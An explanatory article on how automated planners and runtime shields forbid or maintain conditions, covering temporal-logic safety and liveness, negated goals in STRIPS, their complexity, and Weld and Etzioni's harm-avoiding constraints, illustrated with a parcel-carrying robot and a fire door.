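# Negative and maintenance goals in automated planning and safety shielding

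## What it means to forbid or maintain a condition

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance what an agent should do. A planner takes a description of the initial state, a list of the agent's possible actions and their effects, and a goal, and returns a course of action that leads from the initial state to the goal. Textbook goals are mostly states to reach, such as a parcel being at its destination. People also want to prevent some things from happening along the way, or to keep a condition as it is. In *Maintainability*, Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000) held that most agents have states to avoid and conditions to maintain, either in addition to a state to reach or instead of one.

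Researchers have used two methods to forbid or maintain a condition. In the first, they write the restriction into the planning problem, in a language such as STRIPS (1971) or one of its descendants, so that the planner returns only plans that respect it. In the second, a separate program watches the agent while it runs and blocks actions that would break the restriction. Researchers call this program a shield when the agent has learned its behaviour. The two methods developed in parallel.

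### A robot, a parcel and a fire door

Suppose a building has four cells, A, B, C and D. Two-way corridors join A to B, B to D, A to C and C to D, so two routes of equal length lead from A to D. A robot starts at A with a parcel and must carry it to D. At each step it may move along a corridor or wait. It must stay out of B. A fire door at A should also be shut. Passers-by may open it, and the robot can shut it in one step, but only while at A.

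The example has two versions. In the first, moves always succeed. In the second, cell C slopes, so every action the robot takes there, including waiting, moves it to B with probability 0.1 and otherwise has its normal effect.

A state is a complete description of which conditions are true at one moment, for instance "robot at A, parcel on board, door open". An action leads from one state to another. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "move to C, move to D". A policy is a rule that chooses an action for each situation; *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, by Baral, Eiter and colleagues, defines it as a function from states to actions. An agent needs a policy when unexpected events can occur, because a fixed sequence can't adapt if somebody opens a door halfway through. A trajectory is the sequence of states that a plan or policy passes through. The paper also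 allows several outside events in a row between two of the agent's actions, since events in the real world don't take turns with the agent.

If we look only at the robot's position, the plan "move to C, move to D" has one trajectory in the first version: A, C, D. In the second version it has two: A, C, D with probability 0.9 and A, C, B with probability 0.1. No other plan or policy has a better chance of reaching D without entering B, because D's only neighbours are B and C, and waiting in C exposes the robot to the same risk again. A robot that must be certain of avoiding B has to stay at A, so it never delivers the parcel.

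### Six requests that sound alike

In ordinary speech, "keep out of B" and "keep the door shut" can express at least six different requests, and a plan can satisfy one of them while violating another.

A final negative goal requires only that a condition be *false at the end*. If the only requirement is that the robot not be in B when it finishes, the route through B is as good as the route through C. This is the easiest of the six goals to check, because only the last state needs to be examined.

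*False throughout* is stricter. The condition is now an avoid condition, so entering B even once violates it, whatever the robot does later. Only the route through C remains. If the robot starts in B, no plan can satisfy the request.

That last case looks unfair, and a person who says "stay out of B" may mean *do not make it worse*. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, formalized this as dont-disturb. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that is true in the initial state is still true after each action. Their example is a rule that all of one user's files be read-protected. The agent may not make any of those files readable, but it need not protect a file that was readable when it started. Similarly, a robot that finds the fire door open may leave it open. Weld and Etzioni excused old violations because any set of such constraints is then consistent,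 since an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. In their wording, no action may make C false. Their formula is a little laxer because it compares each later state only with the initial one, so a robot that starts in B could leave, come back in, and still satisfy it.

Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker constraint, restore, which uses the same comparison with the initial state but applies it only to the final state. An agent may uncompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again before it finishes. The main goal takes precedence, so if that goal requires a file to end up uncompressed, the agent leaves the file uncompressed.

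Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent is the only cause of change. If passers-by can also open the door, the robot cannot guarantee that it is always shut. Baral and colleagues argue that "always" is the wrong word for maintenance, because maintaining something inherently involves restoring it after it deteriorates. The robot can instead guarantee that each time the door is opened, the shut condition will be *restored within k steps*, for some fixed number k, or, more weakly, *restored eventually*.

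The choice of k matters. Suppose someone opens the door just as the robot reaches D. The robot must go back to C, then to A, then shut the door, which takes three steps in the first version of the example. Under a limit of two steps, it cannot safely deliver the parcel unless it knows that nobody will touch the door. "Eventually" sets no such limit, so it guarantees very little. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a vehicle that may exceed the speed limit for a while but must at some point slow back down. That rule does not limit how long the vehicle may speed.

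The phrase "maintenance goal" can refer to more than one of these. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) separates reactive maintenance goals, where the agent restores the condition after a violation, from proactive ones, where the agent is supposed to avoid violations. A robot that refuels whenever its fuel drops below a threshold has a reactive goal.

### Writing the requests in temporal logic

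Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about a trajectory. A formula without temporal operators concerns a single state. The operators extend it to the states that follow:

- X p ("next") is true if p is true in the next state.
- F p ("eventually") is true if p is true now or in some later state.
- G p ("always") is true if p is true now and in every later state.
- p U q ("until") is true if q is true now or in some later state, and p is true in every state before that one.

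Some authors, including Baral and colleagues, write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G. The letters p and q may stand for formulas that contain operators, and the order of nesting changes the meaning. G F p requires that at every moment p is true then or later, so p is true infinitely often. F G p requires that from some moment on p is always true. If p means that a door is shut, a door that people keep opening and the robot keeps shutting satisfies G F p but not F G p.

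LTL formulas normally describe infinite trajectories, but a plan is finite. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, make a finite trajectory infinite by repeating its final state forever. With that convention and a condition "end" that becomes true when the plan has finished, all six requests have short formulas. In the table, b means the robot is in B and s means the door is shut.

| Request | Formula | A trajectory that breaks it |
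|---|---|---|
| False at the end | G (end → ¬b) | The robot finishes in B |
| False throughout | G ¬b | The robot passes through B on its way to D |
| Do not make it worse | s → G s | The door is shut at first, then open, then shut again |
| Put it back afterwards | s → G (end → s) | The door is shut at first and open when the plan ends |
| Restored within k steps | G (s ∨ X s ∨ … ∨ X…X s), with k X's in the last term | The door is open in k + 1 states in a row |
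| Restored eventually | G F s | From some point on, the door is open forever |

The formula for "put it back afterwards" leaves out the exception for the main goal. A more serious problem is that s → G s becomes false if a passer-by opens the door, even though the robot did nothing. Baral and colleagues point out that the standard temporal logics work on trajectories that don't distinguish changes made by the agent from changes made by the environment. An agent that tries hard and keeps being thwarted therefore looks the same as one that never tries. So they find even G F s too strong in many situations, and their own notion of maintenance requires a return within k steps only if nobody interferes during those steps. This is weaker than the requirement in the table, where the k steps run whether or not anybody interferes.

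### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

An observer could detect five of the six violations in the last column of the table by watching for long enough. The exception is the violation of G F s, which no finite observation can establish because s could still hold later.

Computer scientists met this difference when they tried to prove programs correct. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) separates two kinds of claim about programs that run several processes at once. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". In one example, a producer puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The requirement that the number of messages never fall below zero or rise above b is a safety property. Termination given correct input is a liveness property. Lamport later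 recalled that the pair generalised two older notions for ordinary programs: partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right) and termination. A generalisation was necessary because few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop.

Alpern and Schneider turned the informal pair into definitions. The easiest way in is through the bad prefix, which Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define as a finite sequence that no continuation can turn into a sequence with the property. For G ¬b, any finite trajectory that contains a state in B is a bad prefix. Write P for a property, understood as the set of infinite trajectories that have it. Then:

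- P is a safety property if every trajectory outside P has a bad prefix. In symbols, if σ ∉ P, there is some i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite continuation β, where σᵢ is the first i states of σ.
- P is a liveness property if no finite trajectory is a bad prefix. In symbols, for every finite α there is an infinite β such that αβ ∈ P.

Alpern and Schneider call what happens in a bad prefix "irremediable". Delivering the parcel is a liveness property, written F d, where d means "robot at D". A robot that has not reached D after a thousand steps has not yet violated this property, because it may still go there.

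"Restored within k steps" is a safety property because every violation has a bad prefix. In any trajectory that violates it, the door is open at some moment i and stays open through moment i + k. The prefix ending at moment i + k contains k + 1 consecutive open-door states, and nothing that happens later can remove them. With k = 3, four consecutive open-door states prove a violation.

The argument fails for "restored eventually". Any finite trajectory, even one in which the door has been open for a million steps, can be continued with the door shut forever, and the result satisfies G F s. So no finite trajectory is a bad prefix, and G F s is a liveness property. It is not also a safety property, because a trajectory in which the door is always open violates it without having a bad prefix.

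Kupferman and Vardi cite a test, due to A. P. Sistla, that often saves this work. A formula is a safety formula if, once it is rewritten so that negation applies only to basic conditions, its only temporal operators are G and X. After p → q is rewritten as ¬p ∨ q, every formula in the table except G F s passes. A tool that checks a system against an arbitrary LTL formula has to look for infinite violations, which show up as bad cycles among the system's states. For a safety formula, it can search for a finite bad prefix instead and give the user a finite trace of the violation.

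Deadlines in seconds are slightly harder to classify than deadlines in steps. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) notes that the usual classification fits real-time properties badly. A requirement to respond within a fixed time behaves much like a safety property, but only because time eventually passes any deadline. If each step took half as long as the one before, the clock might never reach the deadline, and no finite beginning of the run would prove that the robot had missed it.

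Liveness properties also differ in whether an observer can ever confirm them. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) considers safety and liveness alongside their complements, including guarantee properties, whose truth a finite prefix can always confirm. Delivery is both a liveness property and a guarantee property, because once the robot has stood at D, F d is true whatever follows. No finite prefix can confirm G F s, because however often the robot has shut the door, it may later stop doing so.

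Many real requests are neither safety nor liveness properties. "Deliver the parcel and never enter B" combines the liveness property F d with the safety property G ¬b. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the set of all trajectories that have no bad prefix for P. S is a safety property and contains P. Let L be P together with every trajectory outside S. Since S contains P, the trajectories in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite trajectory has a continuation in L. If the finite trajectory is a bad prefix for P, all its continuations lie outside S and hence in L; otherwise, it has some continuation in P, and hence in L.

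To prove the safety half, one looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove the liveness half, one looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the robot's distance from D, which goes 2, 1, 0 along the route through C.

A bad prefix marks the point at which a violation is certain, but the agent may have lost the power to rule one out some time before. In the version of the example where C slopes, the trajectory of a robot that has just moved from A to C is not a bad prefix for G ¬b, since the robot might well go on to D. Yet whatever it does next, it lands in B with probability 0.1. A program that steps in only when it detects a bad prefix will always be too late to prevent the violation, and one that must rule out B altogether has to act while the robot is still at A.

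## Negated conditions in STRIPS since 1971

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, is the ancestor of most planning languages in use today. Its designers wanted it to plan for a robot that navigates and rearranges objects. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described the design in a technical note, *STRIPS*, while they were still writing the program. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented it in a paper, also titled *STRIPS*, at a conference in London. The name now refers to the input language more often than to the program.

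### The original program

A world model in STRIPS is a set of first-order logic formulas. For example, AT(B, b) means that object B is at place b. A goal is also a formula. To check whether a model satisfies the goal, STRIPS calls a theorem prover, which adds the goal's negation to the model and looks for a contradiction.

An operator describes an action. It has a precondition, which must follow from the current model for the action to be possible, and two lists of effects. The add list names the facts that become true, and the delete list names those that may stop being true. When the robot goes from a to c, "robot at c" is on the add list and "robot at a" is on the delete list. To compute the next model, STRIPS removes every formula that mentions a fact on the delete list and then inserts the facts on the add list.

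STRIPS assumes that an action changes only what its add and delete lists mention. Fikes and Nilsson used this assumption to deal with the frame problem, the problem of specifying what an action does not change. C. Green's earlier planner posed the whole planning task as a single theorem. It needed a separate axiom for each relation that an action left unchanged, and after every move of the robot it might have to prove again that a box was still in its old place. STRIPS produces each new world model outside the logic and uses the theorem prover only within one model at a time.

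STRIPS handled negated goals from the start. In the worked example of the 1970 note, the robot is at a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The goal is that B be at k and that C not be at c. STRIPS plans for the robot to go to c, push C to b, and then push B from b to k. It first leaves C's destination open, and chooses b only because the robot has to be there for its next push. Nilsson and Fikes add to every model a general law that an object in one place is not in a different place. The final model has no formula stating where C is not, so the prover derives "C is not at c" from this law and "C is at b".

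In full, this goal is "there is a state s such that B is at k in s and C is not at c in s". Both conditions use the same variable s, so they must hold in the same state, the one where the plan ends.

### The propositional version and its dialects

Theoretical work mostly uses a simpler STRIPS without variables or quantifiers. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, defines a planning instance by four components:

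- P, a finite set of conditions, also called atoms, such as "robot at A".
- O, a finite set of operators. Each has conditions that must be true before it, conditions that must be false before it, an add list and a delete list.
- I, the set of conditions that are true at the start.
- G, the goal, which consists of a set G⁺ of conditions that must be true and a set G⁻ of conditions that must be false.

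A state S is the set of conditions that are true in it. Every condition outside S is false, so checking a negated goal only requires looking up the condition in S. In the original program, a missing formula was not necessarily false, so a negated goal needed a proof. An operator with add list Add and delete list Del turns S into (S ∪ Add) \ Del. A plan is a solution if its last state contains all of G⁺ and none of G⁻.

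In the example of the robot and the parcel, the conditions at-A, at-B, at-C and at-D describe the robot's position. The operator "move from A to B" requires at-A, adds at-B and deletes at-A. If the robot must finish at D and not at B, then G⁺ is {at-D} and G⁻ is {at-B}.

Many dialects drop the negative part of preconditions and goals. In *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026), both are plain sets of atoms, and a goal state is any state that contains the goal. Such a dialect has no G⁻ and cannot require a condition to be false, but it keeps the delete list, so actions can still make conditions false. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the usual input language for planners, and its STRIPS subset also keeps the delete list. As *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains, atoms that a PDDL operator does not mention stay unchanged, as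 was assumed in 1970.

### Replacing a negated condition with a new atom

A planner that accepts only positive requirements can still handle negated ones if somebody renames them first. In 1997, Gazen and Knoblock, in *Combining the Expressivity of UCPOP with the Efficiency of Graphplan*, automated this. Graphplan was a fast planner with a very small input language, and UCPOP a slower one with a rich language. Gazen and Knoblock wrote a preprocessor that translates UCPOP problems into Graphplan's language. It removes negated conditions as follows:

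1. Turn the goal into the precondition of an extra operator whose only effect is "goal achieved". From here on, negated goals need no separate treatment.
2. For each condition p that appears negated in some precondition, create a new atom not-p.
3. Wherever an operator adds p, make it also delete not-p. Wherever an operator deletes p, make it also add not-p.
4. Replace "p is false" with not-p in every precondition.
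5. Add not-p to the initial state for every such p that is not already there.

In the robot example, only at-B appears negated, and its complement is off-B. The table omits the extra operator from the first step and shows the goal directly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | at-A | at-A, off-B |
| Move from A to B | adds at-B; deletes at-A | adds at-B; deletes at-A and off-B |
| Move from B to D | adds at-D; deletes at-B | adds at-D and off-B; deletes at-B |
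| Goal | at-D true, at-B false | at-D, off-B |

Exactly one of at-B and off-B is true at the start, and every operator that changes one also changes the other, so exactly one is true in every later state. The translated problem therefore has the same plans as the original. The initial state can become large because a relation with several parameters needs a complement for each combination of objects. However, Gazen and Knoblock report that relations usually have too few parameters for this to matter. With the preprocessor, Graphplan solved all 41 test problems that came with UCPOP, while UCPOP could not solve seven of them within its search limit.

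The method is less safe for derived conditions, which follow from other conditions by a rule. Suppose a rule makes "near danger" true whenever the robot is next to B, and some action requires that the robot not be near danger. Gazen and Knoblock turn rules into operators, so the planner chooses when to apply them. It can then meet the requirement by never applying the rule, even when the robot is next to B. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011), which describes the test problems of a planning competition, discusses this failure. One remedy is to force the planner to work out all derived conditions before it resumes normal planning, but the extra machinery would probably hinder general search methods, according to the paper.

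Gazen and Knoblock also left out UCPOP's safety constraints, which are conditions that the planner must maintain throughout the plan. They thought that a planner should handle these directly. Their preprocessor could translate a requirement that a condition be false at the end of the plan, but not a requirement that it be false throughout.

### What negation does to the difficulty of planning

Bylander studied how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists, and how negation affects that difficulty. The table lists the relevant results, where "effects" means additions and deletions combined.

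| Restriction on the operators | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete |
| At most two preconditions, both positive, and two effects | PSPACE-complete |
| No deletions | NP-complete |
| No deletions and no negated preconditions | Polynomial |
| One effect each and no negated preconditions | Polynomial |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. NP is the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that NP-complete problems are harder than those solvable in polynomial time, but nobody has proved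 either claim.

Planning is in PSPACE even though plans can be very long. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, an algorithm can try every state as a midpoint and repeat the check on each half with N/2 steps. The halving stops after about n rounds, so the algorithm stores only about n states at a time.

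Bylander translated Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into planning problems to show that planning is also as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Some conditions record the symbol in each square of the machine's tape, others record the position of the head, and a few operators carry out each step of the machine. The only goal is the positive condition "accept". The construction uses no negated preconditions or negated goals, so banning them does not make planning easier. The renaming trick also shows this, since it would bring them back with little extra computation.

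Deletions make the general problem much harder. Without them, the set of true conditions can only grow. Each useful step adds at least one condition, so a shortest plan has no more steps than there are conditions. A computer can check such a plan quickly, which puts the problem in NP. The problem is still NP-complete because adding a condition permanently rules out every operator that requires it to be false. Bylander showed this by encoding logical formulas as planning problems. For each variable, one operator selects "true" if "false" has not been selected, and another does the reverse. Nothing can undo a selection, so finding a plan amounts to finding values that satisfy the formula.

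When negated preconditions are also removed, no step can block another. A planner can apply every available operator until nothing new becomes true and then check the goal. If there are negated goals, it first discards the operators that would add a forbidden condition. The renaming trick cannot express negated preconditions here, because an operator that adds p would have to delete not-p, and deletions are not allowed. Negated preconditions therefore make a difference in the third and fourth rows of the table but not in the first two.

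When operators cannot delete facts, requiring a condition to be false at the end is the same as requiring it to be false throughout. A condition that becomes true stays true, so a negative goal on the final state also rules out earlier violations. Once operators can delete facts, a plan can make the condition true, then false again, and still meet the goal.

In the proof for the last row of the table, Bylander remarks that a condition the goal requires to be false might need to be true temporarily. Suppose a parcel is in a cupboard, and the goal is that the robot have the parcel and the cupboard not be open. The robot has to open the cupboard, take the parcel and close the cupboard. Bylander shows that when each operator has one effect and only positive preconditions, any plan can be rearranged so that all additions come before all deletions. A deletion that comes just before an addition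 can swap places with it, because no operator needs a condition to be false. If the addition only restores what the deletion removed, the deletion can be dropped. His algorithm therefore looks for a state in which as many conditions as possible are true and from which the forbidden ones can still be made false. A robot following such a plan might open every cupboard in the building before closing them all, and it would still satisfy the negative goals.

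Planning is NP-complete if each operator has one precondition and one effect, and the effect must be an addition. If the effect may also be a deletion, the problem is at least that hard, but it is unclear whether it is harder. Bylander had guessed that for operators with one effect, the difficulty would increase gradually with the number of preconditions. Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw refuted this in 2014 by proving that two preconditions are enough for PSPACE-completeness.

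Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied the case of one precondition in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, asking how long a shortest plan can be. If its length is always polynomial in the number of conditions, the problem is in NP. A computer search proved that no instance with five conditions (32 states) needs a plan of more than 29 actions. With six conditions (64 states), the maximum is 39, which took about two weeks to establish. They also studied instances in which every condition has an operator that adds it and one that deletes it, with preconditions that do not contradict each other. They proved that in such an instance with 16 or more conditions, a shortest plan skips at least a quarter of all states.

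Three quarters of 2ⁿ is still exponential, so this does not settle the question, although Edelkamp and colleagues suspect that the plans are polynomial. They asked a DeepSeek language model to complete the proof. It produced an argument for a bound proportional to n³, but one of the researchers' own examples, with four conditions, contradicts a step in that argument.

### Expressive power as growth in plan length

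Complexity classes are too coarse to compare the dialects of STRIPS. In *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, Nebel (2000) considers languages ranging from basic STRIPS, with atoms only, to one close to ADL, the richer action language that Weld and Etzioni used in 1994. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for all of them.

Nebel therefore measures how concisely a language can express problems and their plans. A compilation scheme translates the operators of one language into those of another. The translated operators may take up only polynomially more space, but the translation can take any amount of time. The translation must not depend on the initial state or the goal. Otherwise a scheme could solve the problem during translation and output a trivial one with the same answer, and all the languages would appear equally expressive.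 Nebel then classifies schemes by whether plans grow by at most a constant number of steps, by at most a constant factor, or polynomially.

By this measure, negated atoms in preconditions and goals add nothing to basic STRIPS. The translation replaces each negated atom with a complementary atom and preserves the length of every plan.

Conditional effects, which occur only if a further condition is true when the action starts, add expressive power to basic STRIPS. Nebel's example is an action that copies the values of n conditions to n others in a single step. Suppose a translation into basic STRIPS could do the copying in a fixed number of steps, c. With polynomially many operators, there are only polynomially many plans of c steps, but about 2ⁿ possible starting states. For large n, two starting states that differ in at least one of the conditions to copy must therefore share a plan. Because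 a basic STRIPS operator adds and deletes the same atoms in every state, the shared plan has the same effects in both, so it copies at least one value wrongly in one of them.

Gazen and Knoblock kept plans short by making a separate operator for each combination of conditions, up to 2ⁿ operators for an action with n conditional effects. Nebel's result shows that any scheme for removing conditional effects must incur this exponential growth if plans may grow only by a constant factor. If plans may grow polynomially, a scheme can avoid it by working through the effects one at a time.

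Similarly, a plan can evaluate a precondition that combines atoms freely with "and", "or" and "not" piece by piece, with extra steps for each part, but no constant factor limits the growth in plan length for all formulas. If the planner also has incomplete knowledge of the state, a single action may require checking that a formula is true in every state the planner considers possible, so even polynomial growth is not enough unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

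Negating a single atom thus adds much less overhead than the other extensions. The translation also shows that a final negative goal is an ordinary achievement goal, since "not at B" becomes "reach a state in which off-B is true".

### The route through B

Take the plan "move to B, move to D" in the translated problem. It produces three states:

1. at-A, off-B
2. at-B
3. at-D, off-B

The third state contains both goal atoms, so the plan is a solution. In the second state off-B is false, but the planner checks that state only for the next move's precondition, at-B, which is true.

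The routes through B and C end in the same state. Since a STRIPS goal applies only to the last state, no choice of G⁺ and G⁻ can accept the route through C and reject the route through B. The negative goal does not exclude any plan in this example, because a robot at D cannot also be at B.

A user can keep the robot out of B by deleting the operators that enter it or by giving them preconditions that are never true, a kind of change that later methods make automatically. This changes the description of what the robot can do and leaves the goal unchanged. In temporal logic, a STRIPS goal can express G (end → ¬b), which means that the robot is not in B when the plan ends. Expressing G ¬b, which means that the robot is never in B, would require goals that also apply to the intermediate states.

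## Constraints against causing harm, from 1994

A planner given only a goal for the final state may do anything to reach it. Weld and Etzioni illustrated the danger with two machines that achieve their goals. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software robot, or "softbot", brings disk usage below 90% by deleting LaTeX files (the source text of scientific papers) that nobody had backed up to tape. Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which robots must obey people unless an order would lead them to injure someone.

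Weld and Etzioni considered more expressive ways to describe harm. A utility function, which gives every state a numerical value, could weigh one harm against another, but a planner might then have to compare all possible plans to find the best. They judged it intractable to have the agent prove in temporal logic that each action was harmless. They settled for two narrower constraints that an ordinary planner could check while building a plan.

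### Two constraints and their priority

Let W₀ be the initial state, Wⱼ the state after the j-th of n actions, and G the goal. C is a sentence that may contain variables, and Cθ is C with those variables replaced by particular objects, as specified by θ.

- dont-disturb(C): for every θ and every j from 1 to n, if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wⱼ.
- restore(C): for every θ, if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wₙ or G implies that Cθ is false.

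For the softbot, C could be "f is on tape or f is a file on disk". The softbot may then delete a file from the disk only if a copy is on tape.

A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's goal, and the goal takes priority over restore. If the only way to free disk space is to delete files that are not on tape, the agent should refuse. If the only way to carry out a command leaves a file uncompressed, the agent should still carry out the command. The formula for restore is slightly stricter, because it permits leaving a file uncompressed only if the goal itself implies that the file is uncompressed. It is not enough that every plan for the goal leaves the file uncompressed, though the planner still returns a plan in that case because it drops any clean-up it cannot achieve.

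Neither constraint means "keep C true", since both excuse violations that exist at the start. Orders to keep conditions true can contradict each other, and no algorithm can detect this in every case if the conditions are sentences of first-order logic. Dont-disturb constraints never contradict each other, because doing nothing satisfies them all. Weld and Etzioni allow dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which they read as an order not to change P for any object. This reading treats the two halves as separate constraints. If the formula were treated as a single condition, it would impose no constraint, because a contradiction is never true at the start. The consistency of dont-disturb constraints does not guarantee that the agent can reach its goal while obeying them.

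### The test and the four repairs

The planner builds a plan by choosing an unmet subgoal and looking for an action that would achieve it. Before adding the action, it works out when each of the action's effects would break each dont-disturb constraint. For example, an effect that makes P false would break the constraint P ∨ Q when Q is false.

Suppose the softbot considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes the file paper.tex. This would break the constraint if paper.tex is not on tape. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four possible repairs:

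1. *Disavow.* If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner adds the action as it is. This repair is not available here, because paper.tex was on the disk at the start.
2. *Confront.* If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner adds the subgoal that this condition be false when the action begins. This fails too, because the command deletes the file unconditionally.
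3. *Evade.* The planner ensures that the circumstances that would break the constraint do not hold after the action. It uses regression, which computes the weakest condition that must hold before an action for a given formula to hold after it. The command doesn't affect the tape, so paper.tex must be on tape beforehand. The planner makes this a subgoal and adds a step that archives the file.
4. *Refuse.* The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to free space.

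The softbot must therefore archive the file first or leave it alone.

Taken literally, the rule for disavowing allows some violations. Suppose another file, old.tex, is on tape but not on disk at the start. A plan copies it to disk, erases the tape and then deletes the disk copy. Erasing the tape is allowed while the disk copy exists. The planner can then disavow the deletion, because old.tex was not on disk in the initial state. Neither copy remains, although the constraint held for the file at the start.

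Testing an action against a constraint is fast. It takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of conditions in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint, once the constraint is written as "or" clauses joined by "and". The planner runs the test only when it adds an action. The effect on total planning time is harder to predict. Each time the planner rejects an action, it has fewer options to explore, which can speed up the search, but the remaining safe plans may be much longer, and the planner may even search forever.

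### Why cleaning up can fail

For restore constraints, the planner first finds a plan for the user's goal without considering tidiness. It then lists every protected condition that the plan's actions break and tries to add steps that make those conditions true again. Cleaning can make a new mess, as when someone wipes crumbs from a counter onto a clean floor, so the planner also checks the steps it adds. It can then plan to sweep the floor or to catch the crumbs.

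This procedure can fail to find a tidy plan even when one exists. In the example of the robot and the parcel, suppose the floor of cell B is wet cement, and the user wants the robot to restore any smooth floor it marks. The routes through B and C are equally long, so the first phase may choose B. If the robot cannot smooth cement, the second phase fails, even though the route through C would have left no marks. The planner could revise its first choice, but it might then have to search through every plan that achieves the goal.

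Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they examined. They suggest that most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible, and that planners can usually handle clean-up goals in any order. If both are true, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the main plan.

### The open fire door

Let C be "the fire door is shut". If the door is open at the start, C is false in W₀, so every plan satisfies both dont-disturb(C) and restore(C), even one in which the robot shuts the door and opens it again. A user who wants the door shut has to include that in the goal.

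If the door is shut at the start, dont-disturb(C) forbids the robot from opening it, while restore(C) lets the robot open the door if it shuts it again before finishing. Neither constraint accounts for passers-by, whom Weld and Etzioni leave out of their model. They also assume that the agent knows the whole initial state, that actions have predictable effects, and that each action's description lists everything it changes. They say the most important assumptions to weaken are that the world is static and that the agent has complete information.

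Weld and Etzioni suggest adding an argument that states whose actions a constraint covers. If that argument is "everyone", restore would require the robot to shut doors that other people had opened. But the robot doesn't know what those people want, so it might shut a door while somebody is carrying furniture through it. It would also need a way to tell when that person has finished. An agent that tried to prevent all harm might spend its time looking for dangers instead of working, and they expect users would find it extremely annoying.

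Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, dropped the assumption that actions have predictable effects. They used Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to next states with known probabilities. They defined four types of constraint that forbid or require certain behaviour, and gave an algorithm that finds the best policy obeying them. They proved the algorithm correct and reported results from a real deployment.

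Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, included outside events that happen at fixed times. They determine whether the agent caused a harm by considering what would have happened if it had skipped some of its actions. A plan satisfies their do-no-harm principle if every harm in its final state would still be there whichever actions the agent had skipped. For example, if an open door counts as a harm, a robot that leaves an already open door alone satisfies the principle, but one that shuts the door and reopens it does not, because the door would have stayed shut if the robot had skipped the last step. The principle allows harm that the agent later undoes, as restore does.

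Their stricter "Asimovian" principle also rejects a plan if it ends in a harm that another plan could have prevented. This would make the robot shut the door. But the principle can reject every available plan, as it does in the trolley problem, where a runaway tram will kill either five people or one.

Both principles are much harder to check than dont-disturb. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ selections of actions to skip. Lindner and colleagues proved that checking a plan for do-no-harm is co-NP-complete. A selection that avoids the harm is a short proof of a violation, but there is probably no equally short proof that a plan is acceptable. Checking the Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself. Weld and Etzioni avoid this difficulty by comparing later states with the initial state instead of with hypothetical runs.

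### Preserving facts, goals and policies

Dont-disturb and restore require the user to list what the agent should protect. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) tried to do without such a list. They define a side effect as any change that a plan causes and the goal does not ask for, and they look for plans with as few side effects as possible. They suggest that planning researchers had overlooked side effects because experts usually write a planning problem by hand for one task, often without the conditions needed to describe its side effects. For example, a planner cannot avoid breaking a vase if no condition records whether the vase is broken.

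They propose three things to preserve:

- *Facts.* The planner minimises the number of conditions, other than those in the goal, that differ between the first and last states.
- *Other agents' goals.* The user lists goals that particular agents might pursue next and gives each a weight. The planner minimises the total weight of the goals that those agents could have achieved at the start but cannot achieve after the plan.
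- *Other agents' policies.* The user also specifies how each agent would pursue its goal. A goal now counts as lost if that policy no longer achieves it, even if a different one would.

The weights can express how likely an agent is to pursue a goal, or how important it is to keep the option open.

Preserving facts discourages good changes as well as bad ones. If the fire door is open at the start and the goal does not mention it, this method counts shutting it as a side effect and discourages the robot from doing so. Weld and Etzioni's constraints leave the robot free to shut the door.

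Klassen and colleagues illustrate the other two measures with a robot truck that drives to a factory. The truck leaves oil in every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. It can clean up to three cells, and with a suitable route it can keep the tree and the fountain reachable and block only the wood. But the raccoon then has to take a detour, so two of the animals' three original policies fail.

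### Side effects as action costs

Klassen and colleagues compile each version into a planning problem in which actions have costs. A technical appendix contains a proof that the lowest-cost plans have the fewest side effects, or side effects with the lowest total weight. They adapted an existing method for turning soft goals, which a plan may leave unmet for a penalty, into action costs. Once the agent has reached its own goal, a special action ends the normal part of the plan, and bookkeeping actions then add up the side effects.

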